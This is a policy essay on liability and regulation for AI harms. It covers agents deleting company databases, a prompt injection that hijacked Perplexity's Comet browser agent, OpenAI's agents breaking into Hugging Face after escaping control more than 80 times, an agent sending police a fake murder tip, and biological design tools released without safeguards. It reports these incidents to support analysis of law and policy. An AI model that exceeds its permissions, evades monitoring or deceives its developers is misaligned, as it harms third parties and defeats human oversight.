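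Agents could fail at the same time because nearly all those in the Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If 100,000 companies gave an agent the kind of access PocketOS did, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing its database, there would be about 100 accidents a year, which hosts could handle one at a time. But if a faulty model update led agents to delete 10,000 databases in one afternoon, at an average loss of $100,000, the damage would be $1 billion. If each database took an engineer an hour to restore, twenty engineers working around the clock would need about three weeks. Hosts could automate much of this work, but only if their own backups had survived.

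Attackers could exploit the same permissions. In 2025 security researchers found that an attacker could take control of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, by hiding instructions in a web page. Unlike a confused agent, which deletes whatever it happens to reach, an attacker could choose the most valuable target and wait until many companies were exposed.

A careless supplier could also harm a careful organization. The rental companies had not chosen the agent, the token or the host, and they had no way of knowing that their bookings depended on them. A hospital that bans agents from its network may still buy its scheduling software from a company as small as PocketOS. To protect itself, the hospital would have to ask each supplier which agents can reach its data, and whether anyone has recently restored a backup that those agents cannot delete.

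## Biological design tools released without safeguards

Biological design tools could contribute to a much larger disaster than an agent with too much access, which mainly endangers the companies that depend on it. The people who make these tools usually mean well. The tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as DNA sequences and protein structures. Some predict, for example, whether a mutation causes disease, while others design new proteins or whole genomes. Scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines.

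The same abilities could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns in its *Statement on biosecurity risks* that a sophisticated attacker could use such tools to cause an outbreak as damaging as Covid-19 or much worse. People worry that chatbots will help attackers who have little training. According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, some biological tools could instead advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. Well-meaning users could also do harm if they built a dangerous organism that a tool had designed and then let it escape, as laboratories have done with natural pathogens.

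Universities make the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Their researchers are the clearest example of well-meaning developers whose releases could add to a catastrophe. Academics compete to publish first, but those who publish a model's code, data and weights are following the scientific principle that others should be able to check and reuse the work, rather than cutting corners.

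### How few tools have safeguards

Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any safeguard. They had given priority to recent models that were especially capable, large or influential, so obscure student projects do not explain the low figure. The safeguards they counted were filtering dangerous data out of the training set, evaluating risks, refusing dangerous requests and controlling access. The most capable models, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

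Epoch AI, which published this count, has since repeated it on a larger scale. Its staff searched academic databases for models released since September 2024 and found roughly 34,000 candidate papers. They used language models to discard irrelevant papers and extract details from the rest, which left 1,196 models. Only 3.2% had a documented safeguard, and the inclusion of general-purpose language models such as GPT and Claude, nearly all of which have safeguards, raised that share. Among the other models, it was 1.4%, or roughly 17 models. About six of those were trained on filtered data.

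Epoch AI counted a model as having a safeguard only if its developers had done something to reduce the risk. Stating that they had considered the dangers did not count, and neither did ordinary data cleaning. Staff checked by hand every model that appeared to have a safeguard, but not every model that appeared to have none, so they probably missed some safeguards. Even if they missed half, under 3% of the models other than large language models would have one.

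The low percentage does not prove that academic developers are negligent, because many of these models may not need a safeguard. A model that predicts how well a drug dissolves, for example, is of little use to a terrorist. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) argued that only a narrow set of advanced biological models warranted oversight. Whether the models in that set have safeguards matters more than the overall percentage.

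### The tools that cause most concern

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the most worrying tools in their 2025 Global Risk Index. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes their method. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, mostly by searching the scientific literature, and narrowed these to 367 that might have frontier capabilities. From those they picked 57 to represent a range of tasks, designs and abilities that someone could misuse. They scored each tool on those abilities, its maturity and its availability, then combined the scores.

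RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools (23%) Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they needed case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source.

The researchers deliberately picked advanced tools, so the 23% does not apply to all 1,131. The finding about openness is also partly a result of the scoring, which counted a tool's availability towards its rating. An open tool was therefore more likely to be rated Red than a closed one with the same abilities. The eight open tools are still just as hard to recall.

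The ratings are hard to check because, as *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* points out, the index does not name the tools it assessed. Withholding the names is sensible, since a public list would help attackers choose a tool. Epoch AI likewise shares its data on safeguards only on request, so the public cannot combine the two studies to find out how many of the 13 Red tools have safeguards, which would be the best measure of carelessness in this field.

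### What the makers of Evo 2 left out

One academic group did take a precaution. Researchers mainly from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research institute in California, built Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, with colleagues at the chip company Nvidia and several universities. They trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from across the tree of life. In tests on a gene linked to breast cancer, it was over 90% accurate at predicting which mutations were harmless and which might cause disease, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). The team published the model's weights, code and training data.

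Before training Evo 2, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model was poor at predicting the DNA of these viruses, and that its predictions about mutations in human viruses had no correlation with laboratory measurements. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random. The model still performed very well on human genes and bacteria, so the loss was mostly confined to the excluded viruses. The exclusion offers limited protection in an open model, because its makers warn that further training may undo it.

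Leaving out data adds almost nothing to the cost of training. The main drawback is that researchers who study human viruses for good reasons now need a different model. Brian Hie, one of Evo 2's makers, told The New York Times (2026) that the team "just wanted to be extra careful". Moritz Hanke, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called the precaution commendable because developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere".

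Other academics have had to decide for themselves whether their models are dangerous. *Protein Set Transformer* describes the risk of its model, which was trained on viruses, as low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. That assessment may well be right, but the share of dangerous data is only indirect evidence of what a model has learned, which Brixi and colleagues' tests measured more directly.

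### Why rules based on computing power miss these tools

Some governments use training compute, the number of calculations performed to train a model, to decide which AI models need oversight. This works fairly well for language models because those trained with more compute are usually more capable. But Epoch AI found that progress in biological models seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data. A small model trained on sensitive data could therefore be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on harmless data.

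Training Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ calculations, making it one of the largest biological models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶, about 44 times higher. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* notes that the order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded that, but most biological models are far smaller. *AI and biosecurity* proposed also covering smaller models if their developers trained them on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. That is a better rule, although somebody would have to decide which data are sensitive.

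### The case against restrictions

Sceptics argue that nobody has shown how much these tools add to the danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the evidence and found that studies were often speculative or used weak methods. It concluded that the biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk.

In August 2026, scientists at the Arc Institute published a study in which they used an Evo model to design new viruses that infect only bacteria. They made 285 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses, some of which multiplied faster than a well-known natural relative. The study shows that AI can design a simple working genome. It also partly supports the sceptics, because 94% of the selected designs failed, the successful ones closely resembled natural viruses, and experts had to build and test every selected design.

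The sceptics' best argument is probably that turning a computer design into an organism takes laboratory skill. *From prompts to genomes* stresses that a plausible sequence may not work. Making long pieces of DNA and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive, as Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* notes. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its anthrax attack failed.

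However, this barrier mostly stops novices, and the main worry about biological tools is that they could help people who already have laboratory skills. The computer work is also getting easier. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that researchers can now give an AI agent general directions and let it operate the biological software. A skilled microbiologist who cannot program may no longer need a programmer's help.

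Restrictions can also do harm. Someone designing a vaccine may need the data that Evo 2 lacks, and people can die when a vaccine arrives late. NTI's interviews suggest that the safeguards on language models often block harmless biological work. Checks on who may use a tool could also favour famous institutions over small laboratories in countries where outbreaks are more likely to begin. These are good reasons not to restrict most tools, but they don't apply to a short risk assessment before release, which takes nothing away from users unless it finds a problem.

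### Negligence without an accepted standard

A court judging an academic developer would find little customary practice to compare the developer's conduct with. The Hand formula, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, would not help much either, because nobody can reliably estimate the small probabilities involved. Suppose a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, and assessing a tool and acting on the result would cost $50,000. The developer would have to take this precaution if it cut the chance of a pandemic by more than 1 in 20 million. If acting on the result also cost society $5 million in lost research, the threshold would be about 1 in 200,000.

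Whether a developer could have foreseen the harm is a better guide to negligence. The maker of a tool that improves enzymes for washing powder has little reason to think about weapons, but a group whose model predicts the properties of dangerous viruses has strong reason to, especially after several years of public warnings. Pointing out that few other developers take precautions would be a weak defence, as it was for the tugboat without a radio.

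But a radio was cheap and plainly useful, while it is often unclear which safeguard would work in an open biological model, so leaving out a particular safeguard is often not negligent. Releasing such a model in late 2026 without any risk assessment is probably negligent. Evo 2's developers showed that a largely academic team could carry out such an assessment. They also followed a set of voluntary commitments on responsible biological design from 2024, which a court might treat as the beginnings of a standard. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's larger survey had a documented risk assessment.

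Some developers acknowledge that their model could be misused, say that the benefits outweigh the risks, and do nothing more. The acknowledgment shows that they knew of the danger. A court could therefore find them reckless unless the benefits justified the risk, and the developers would need some evidence that they did.

### Who could set a standard

Funders are in the best position to act early, because they can set conditions before the work begins. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in certain ways. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, so the policy punishes negligence as well as concealment. But it does not prohibit research done purely on computers, unless a foreign country,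 institution or person of concern is involved. For AI in biology, the White House will only set up a monitoring group.

The policy does apply when a funded project plans to make a dangerous computer-designed organism. But if a model is open, the person who does the laboratory work may have no connection to its developers and no grant to lose. Funders could address this by requiring a risk assessment before a group releases any model of particular concern. RAND is developing an online calculator that would let developers estimate a tool's risk and find suitable safeguards, which should make such a requirement easy to meet.

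Journals could ask for the same assessment, but they usually see a model only after its release. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, and *Nature* did not publish the paper until 2026. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) argues that older forms of oversight relied on things institutions could see, such as proposals, manuscripts and shipments, whereas a dangerous ability may be hidden in a model's weights. A journal's rule would still influence authors who knew about it before they released their model.

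Websites that host models could control access on behalf of university groups, which rarely have staff to check who their users are. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes matching access to a tool's level of risk and verifying that users are legitimate, while letting anyone download low-risk tools. A standard would not have to reach every group directly, because about a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey were fine-tuned from existing ones, and 58 came from a single family, ESM-2.

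Companies that make DNA to order can prevent harm by refusing to make dangerous sequences, whatever the developer intended. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking US lawmakers to require screening of these orders, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). But Zakaria describes how Microsoft researchers found that some AI-designed sequences could get past the existing checks, a finding that led to better checks. Developers could give screening companies early access to a powerful new tool and delay its release until the companies have updated their checks, one of the uses Trump and colleagues suggest for a pause before release.

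## Liability: California's suit against OpenAI and the case for strict liability

Funders, journals and DNA companies can stop some careless releases. Courts, unlike them, can make a developer pay for harm that has already happened, and the prospect of paying might make other developers more careful. On 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that attack and similar ones.

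### What California alleges

Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC, the company, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it, in San Francisco Superior Court. He claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. He argues that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests and provided neither. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares.

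In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it then obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

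No judge had ruled on Bonta's allegations by early December. He makes them on "information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for facts they believe but cannot yet vouch for. OpenAI has published much of the story, including the warnings its staff received before the break-in, so the parties will probably argue more about what its managers knew and whether its public statements misled anyone. The figure of 80 could include both agents that briefly reached a forbidden web page and agents that attacked another company.

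OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The claim that the problem is common has some support. METR told Congress that many leading labs rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). But OpenAI was not running its usual monitors on the tests that led to the break-in, so it fell short even of that practice.

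Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them and repay people who lost money. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, and with a million such people, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

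The order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than the money, because a court can stop a public nuisance before it causes a disaster. But the nuisance claim is the less predictable of the two. Three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a nuisance case over lead paint in California homes, but a California judge rejected a similar case against opioid makers in 2021.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began its own inquiry in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in October that the agency was seeking documents about incidents and safeguards (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.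 This test resembles the Hand formula. However, the agency can usually fine a company only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order, so a first offence may cost the company little.

### What a private victim has to prove

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Hugging Face would have an unusually easy case because it has a log of the attack and OpenAI's admission that its agents were responsible, both of which most victims would lack.

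Duty is the simplest step when someone is hurt, because everyone owes strangers reasonable care to avoid injuring them or damaging their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). The duty is much narrower for emotional harm and for purely financial losses, which are often the main result of a cyberattack. A patient injured when a hospital's computers failed could therefore sue more easily than a shop that lost a week's sales. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* would extend the duty to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer, such as by committing fraud.

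Breach is harder to prove, because nobody has settled how careful an AI developer must be. Courts usually look for a safety statute or industry standard that the defendant ignored, and few exist for general-purpose AI. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary guidance, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can already serve as evidence of reasonable practice. But Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts examine breach too narrowly. After a car crash, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but they don't consider whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a lab ran the usual tests without asking whether it should have built the model at all.

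Ramakrishnan suggests a remedy for victims who cannot find out what a developer did wrong. If a model did something that would be a crime if a person did it, or was plainly less safe than people could expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of a breach. This seems fair, because the developer holds the logs and could use them to show that it had been careful.

Causation is the hardest step to prove when other people contribute to the harm. A person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone whose model it was. Even if they find out, the lab, the fine-tuner and the deployer can each blame the others, as the companies involved in the PocketOS deletion did. A criminal's involvement usually excuses a developer only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and labs that publish warnings about misuse will struggle to argue that. But van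 der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Nuclear operators, by contrast, are liable for what intruders do if security was inadequate.

The size of the harm can also weaken liability. Judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair, and victims who each lose $50 rarely find a lawsuit worthwhile.

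Negligence law may even discourage safety testing, because a future plaintiff could use a record of a dangerous result as evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require the tests, treat them as evidence of care, or make developers liable for some risks whether or not they were negligent.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were, because courts consider these activities abnormally dangerous. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts weigh how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is.

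Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to the creation of powerful AI systems that their makers do not understand. Under negligence law, a lab that had run all the standard tests would probably owe nothing if someone bypassed its safeguards and used the model for a huge scam, even if its engineers had expected the safeguards to fail. Under strict liability, the lab would have to pay damages, which would give it a reason to invent better safeguards or delay the release. Weil argues that strict liability suits a field where even the best existing precautions may be inadequate and developers know more than regulators.

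The two rules can lead to different decisions even when a lab is careful. Suppose a model still has a 1-in-500 chance of causing $1 billion in harm after the lab has taken every reasonable precaution. The expected harm is $2 million. If the release would earn the lab $1.5 million, the lab would release the model under negligence law but not under strict liability. Withholding it would be right if the lab's profit were the only benefit. But if the model would also give the public $5 million in benefits that the lab cannot charge for, such as faster medical research, strict liability would prevent a release worth a net $4.5 million to society. This is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring negligence. Weil replies that liability would slow AI only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, but that holds only for benefits the lab can turn into revenue.

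The case for strict liability is stronger for risks that remain after a lab has been careful than for harms that cheap precautions would prevent, which ordinary negligence law covers. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (July 2026), Porcaro called OpenAI's break-in a "perfect example" of an activity that needs strict liability, but it is a poor example because cheap precautions would probably have prevented it.

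Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for risks of physical harm, not data theft or lost money. Courts also rarely add activities to the list, and they typically stop applying strict liability to a dangerous object once it has left its maker's hands, which would exempt open-weight models. A legislature would therefore probably have to write a new rule for AI. The Future of Life Institute proposed one that would hold developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable if those systems caused a catastrophe (Tsalidis 2026, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*).

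### Developers with too little to lose

Neither rule has much effect on a developer that cannot pay. Consider again the lab that has a duty to run a $200,000 safety evaluation because it would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion in harm. If the lab is worth only $5 million, it would go bankrupt long before it had paid $1 billion. The most it can lose is $5 million, so to its owners the evaluation is worth

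0.001 × $5,000,000 = $5,000

which is a fortieth of what it costs. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Strict liability makes no difference to the sum, because $5 million is all the lab has under either rule. The evaluation would pay for itself only if the lab had at least $200 million to lose.

This problem is worst for small labs, start-ups that fine-tune other companies' models, and hobbyists, but it affects every developer to some degree. Liability for a pandemic that cost $1 trillion would bankrupt almost any company. A large company could also put a risky project into a small subsidiary, whose debts the parent would not usually have to pay. Weil acknowledges that victims may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in their country.

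### Insurance, minimum capital and shared liability

There are several ways to put more money at stake. The table shows how much the same $200,000 evaluation would be worth to those who would have to pay for the disaster.

| Who would pay | Most they could lose | Value of the evaluation to them |
|---|---|---|
| A lab worth $5 million | $5 million | $5,000 |
| The same lab and an insurer that covers $100 million | $105 million | $105,000 |
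| A lab that must hold $200 million in capital | $200 million | $200,000 |
| The $5 million lab and an insurer that covers the rest of the loss | $1 billion | $1 million |
| The $5 million lab and a cloud company that can pay the rest | $1 billion | $1 million |

Weil's framework includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. An insurer that covered almost the whole $1 billion would need to charge about $1 million for the untested model but could charge far less for one that had passed the evaluation, so the lab would save money by testing. An insurer might also notice a danger that a careless lab had missed.

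This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk. If it wrongly put the chance at 1 in 10,000, it would charge about $100,000, and the lab would have no financial reason to buy a $200,000 test. If it put the chance at 1 in 100, it would charge about $10 million, twice what the lab is worth. There are no past AI catastrophes to show which figure is right. Insurers also usually cap their cover, and the table shows that even $100 million would not be enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that some researchers doubt that insurers supervise their customers as closely as this plan requires.

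Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when it made insurance compulsory and capped the industry's liability at the amount of insurance available. This helps victims receive money quickly, but they or taxpayers must bear any loss above the cap. Weil rejects a cap for AI because a cap is meant to help compensate people, whereas he thinks AI liability should mainly prevent the disaster.

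*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that strict liability could greatly raise the cost of insuring potential victims against injury, leaving them worse off if the gain in safety were smaller than the extra cost. This objection is serious for everyday injuries, which health and home insurance often cover already, but weaker for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt those insurers too.

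A minimum capital requirement is simpler because nobody has to price each model. But the $200 million needed in the example would exclude nearly every start-up and volunteer project, including careful ones. It would also protect large companies from competition, including some that have made serious mistakes.

Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could share liability, with each responsible for the whole loss. A cloud company with billions of dollars at stake would probably insist that a small customer run the evaluation. It might also refuse small customers altogether, because it cannot easily see what they do with its machines. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers have no host to share the liability. Kahn warns that strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' markets. A lab that had to pay for its customers'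 mistakes might prefer to do the work itself.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers two alternatives. One gives developers immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems. That could appeal to a large lab, but a firm with $5 million gains little from immunity from damages it could never pay. The other is a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. It would help victims quickly, but would make developers more careful only if the riskier ones had to contribute more.

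### Punishing near misses

Some disasters would be too large to insure. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that nobody could compensate. Extinction would leave no one to sue, and a smaller disaster could still destroy the courts.

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. A court would order the developer to compensate those people and to pay punitive damages for the risk that a system that deceives people might have caused a much larger disaster.

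The plan depends on how often near misses occur. If a developer and its insurer could pay at most $1 billion per case, and there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the awards could add up to the full cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. With only ten near misses, they could add up to $10 billion at most. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that misbehaving agents do cause near misses, but there might be none before someone used a biological design tool to make a pathogen.

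Punitive damages would also have little effect on the $5 million lab. Even if the damages for each near miss took everything the lab had, and the evaluation prevented all ten near misses as well as the catastrophe, the evaluation would be worth only about $55,000 to the lab's owners.

Existing law is another obstacle, because California generally allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. Conscious disregard of people's safety can count as malice, but negligence alone cannot. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that juries may not use them to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. A near miss that did $10 million of damage would therefore rarely lead to more than about $90 million in punitive damages, even if the catastrophe it nearly caused would have cost $1 trillion. A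 statute could change California's rule, but not the constitutional limits.

### Objections from open-source developers and the problem of delay

Open-source developers have good reason to fear strict liability. A volunteer who gives a model away earns nothing from it, but could owe large damages if a stranger misused it. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, shows one way to limit this problem. It makes software companies pay for certain harms from defective products without proof of negligence, but exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A similar exemption for small models would add little risk, but exempting the most powerful open-weight models would be much riskier because nobody can recall them.

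Compensation often comes too late to help the victims or improve the product. A tort case can take years, sometimes decades, while an AI model can be out of date within months. Developers who understand the danger will probably take precautions to avoid being sued, long before any court orders them to pay, as Weil and other supporters of liability can argue. But careless developers often don't understand it. A rich lab that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would value the $200,000 evaluation at only $100,000 and skip it, even if it expected to pay for all the harm.

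Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability should support regulation, not replace it. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability most directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. On carelessness, van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument, because an enforced duty to test applies even to a lab that underestimates the danger or could never pay for the harm. Liability is still valuable for encouraging precautions that a regulator did not think of.

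### Rulings and bills up to December 2026

Courts have only begun to decide how negligence law applies to general-purpose AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish how much care the company owed.

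*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, have said existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for the federal government to use in this way. Several members of Congress want to change that law.

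Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Courts have more often held that software is not a product. The act would let victims and attorneys general sue developers over a defective design or a failure to warn.

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley had said it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). A recklessness test would not cover a lab that never noticed the danger, although victims might still be able to sue for ordinary negligence.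 At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability, noting that criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent.

A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill could help people like PocketOS's customers, who were harmed by an agent they had not chosen.

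Senators have also discussed a federal duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). But the draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress worded the override too broadly, it could prevent suits like Bonta's, which rely on older state laws not written for AI. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

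## Laws that require testing and reporting

A statute can require precautions that the threat of a lawsuit would not persuade a careless developer to take. The main American example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires a good deal of reporting but very little testing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

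### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

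Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. The National Law Review lists this among the duties already in effect. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models.

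The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

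Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk (unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour).

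This list leaves out most near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had to report it only if the agents' conduct counted as the kind of deception in the fourth category. SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report the fake murder tip that its agent sent to the police.

The act also prohibits frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections cover only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents, so they might not cover an ordinary engineer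 who noticed agents using the internet without permission. Older California law protects other employees who report that their company has broken the law.

Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a company commits in its framework to an evaluation that costs $200,000. It would expect to save money by skipping the evaluation if it thought its chance of paying the maximum penalty was below 20%. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but face no civil penalty under the act.

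### Fixed duties and self-written promises

| Duty in SB 53 | Who owes it | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model by its release | All frontier developers | The statute |
| Report critical safety incidents on time | All frontier developers | The statute |
| Leave safety whistleblowers unpunished | All frontier developers | The statute |
| Follow a published safety framework | Large developers | Mostly the company |
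| Assess models for catastrophic risk | Large developers | The company's framework |

The first three duties apply whatever the developer intended. A company that misses the deadline for reporting an incident cannot excuse itself by showing that it meant no harm. Developers must also publish risk assessments by the time they release a model. If SB 53 had been in force in July 2025, xAI would have broken the law by publishing Grok 4's safety results six weeks after release, assuming the model was above the compute threshold.

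The duties that involve testing depend much more on what a company promises. Its framework must describe its approach to ten matters, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities and whether it uses outside assessors, but the act sets no minimum standard for the tests. A company that promises to test every model for biological risks must do so. Promising to test "where appropriate" commits it to very little, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the framework vague.

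California had considered stronger rules. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened experts to advise on a new one. The committee also reports that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

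California may now restore some of what it dropped. On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

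### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

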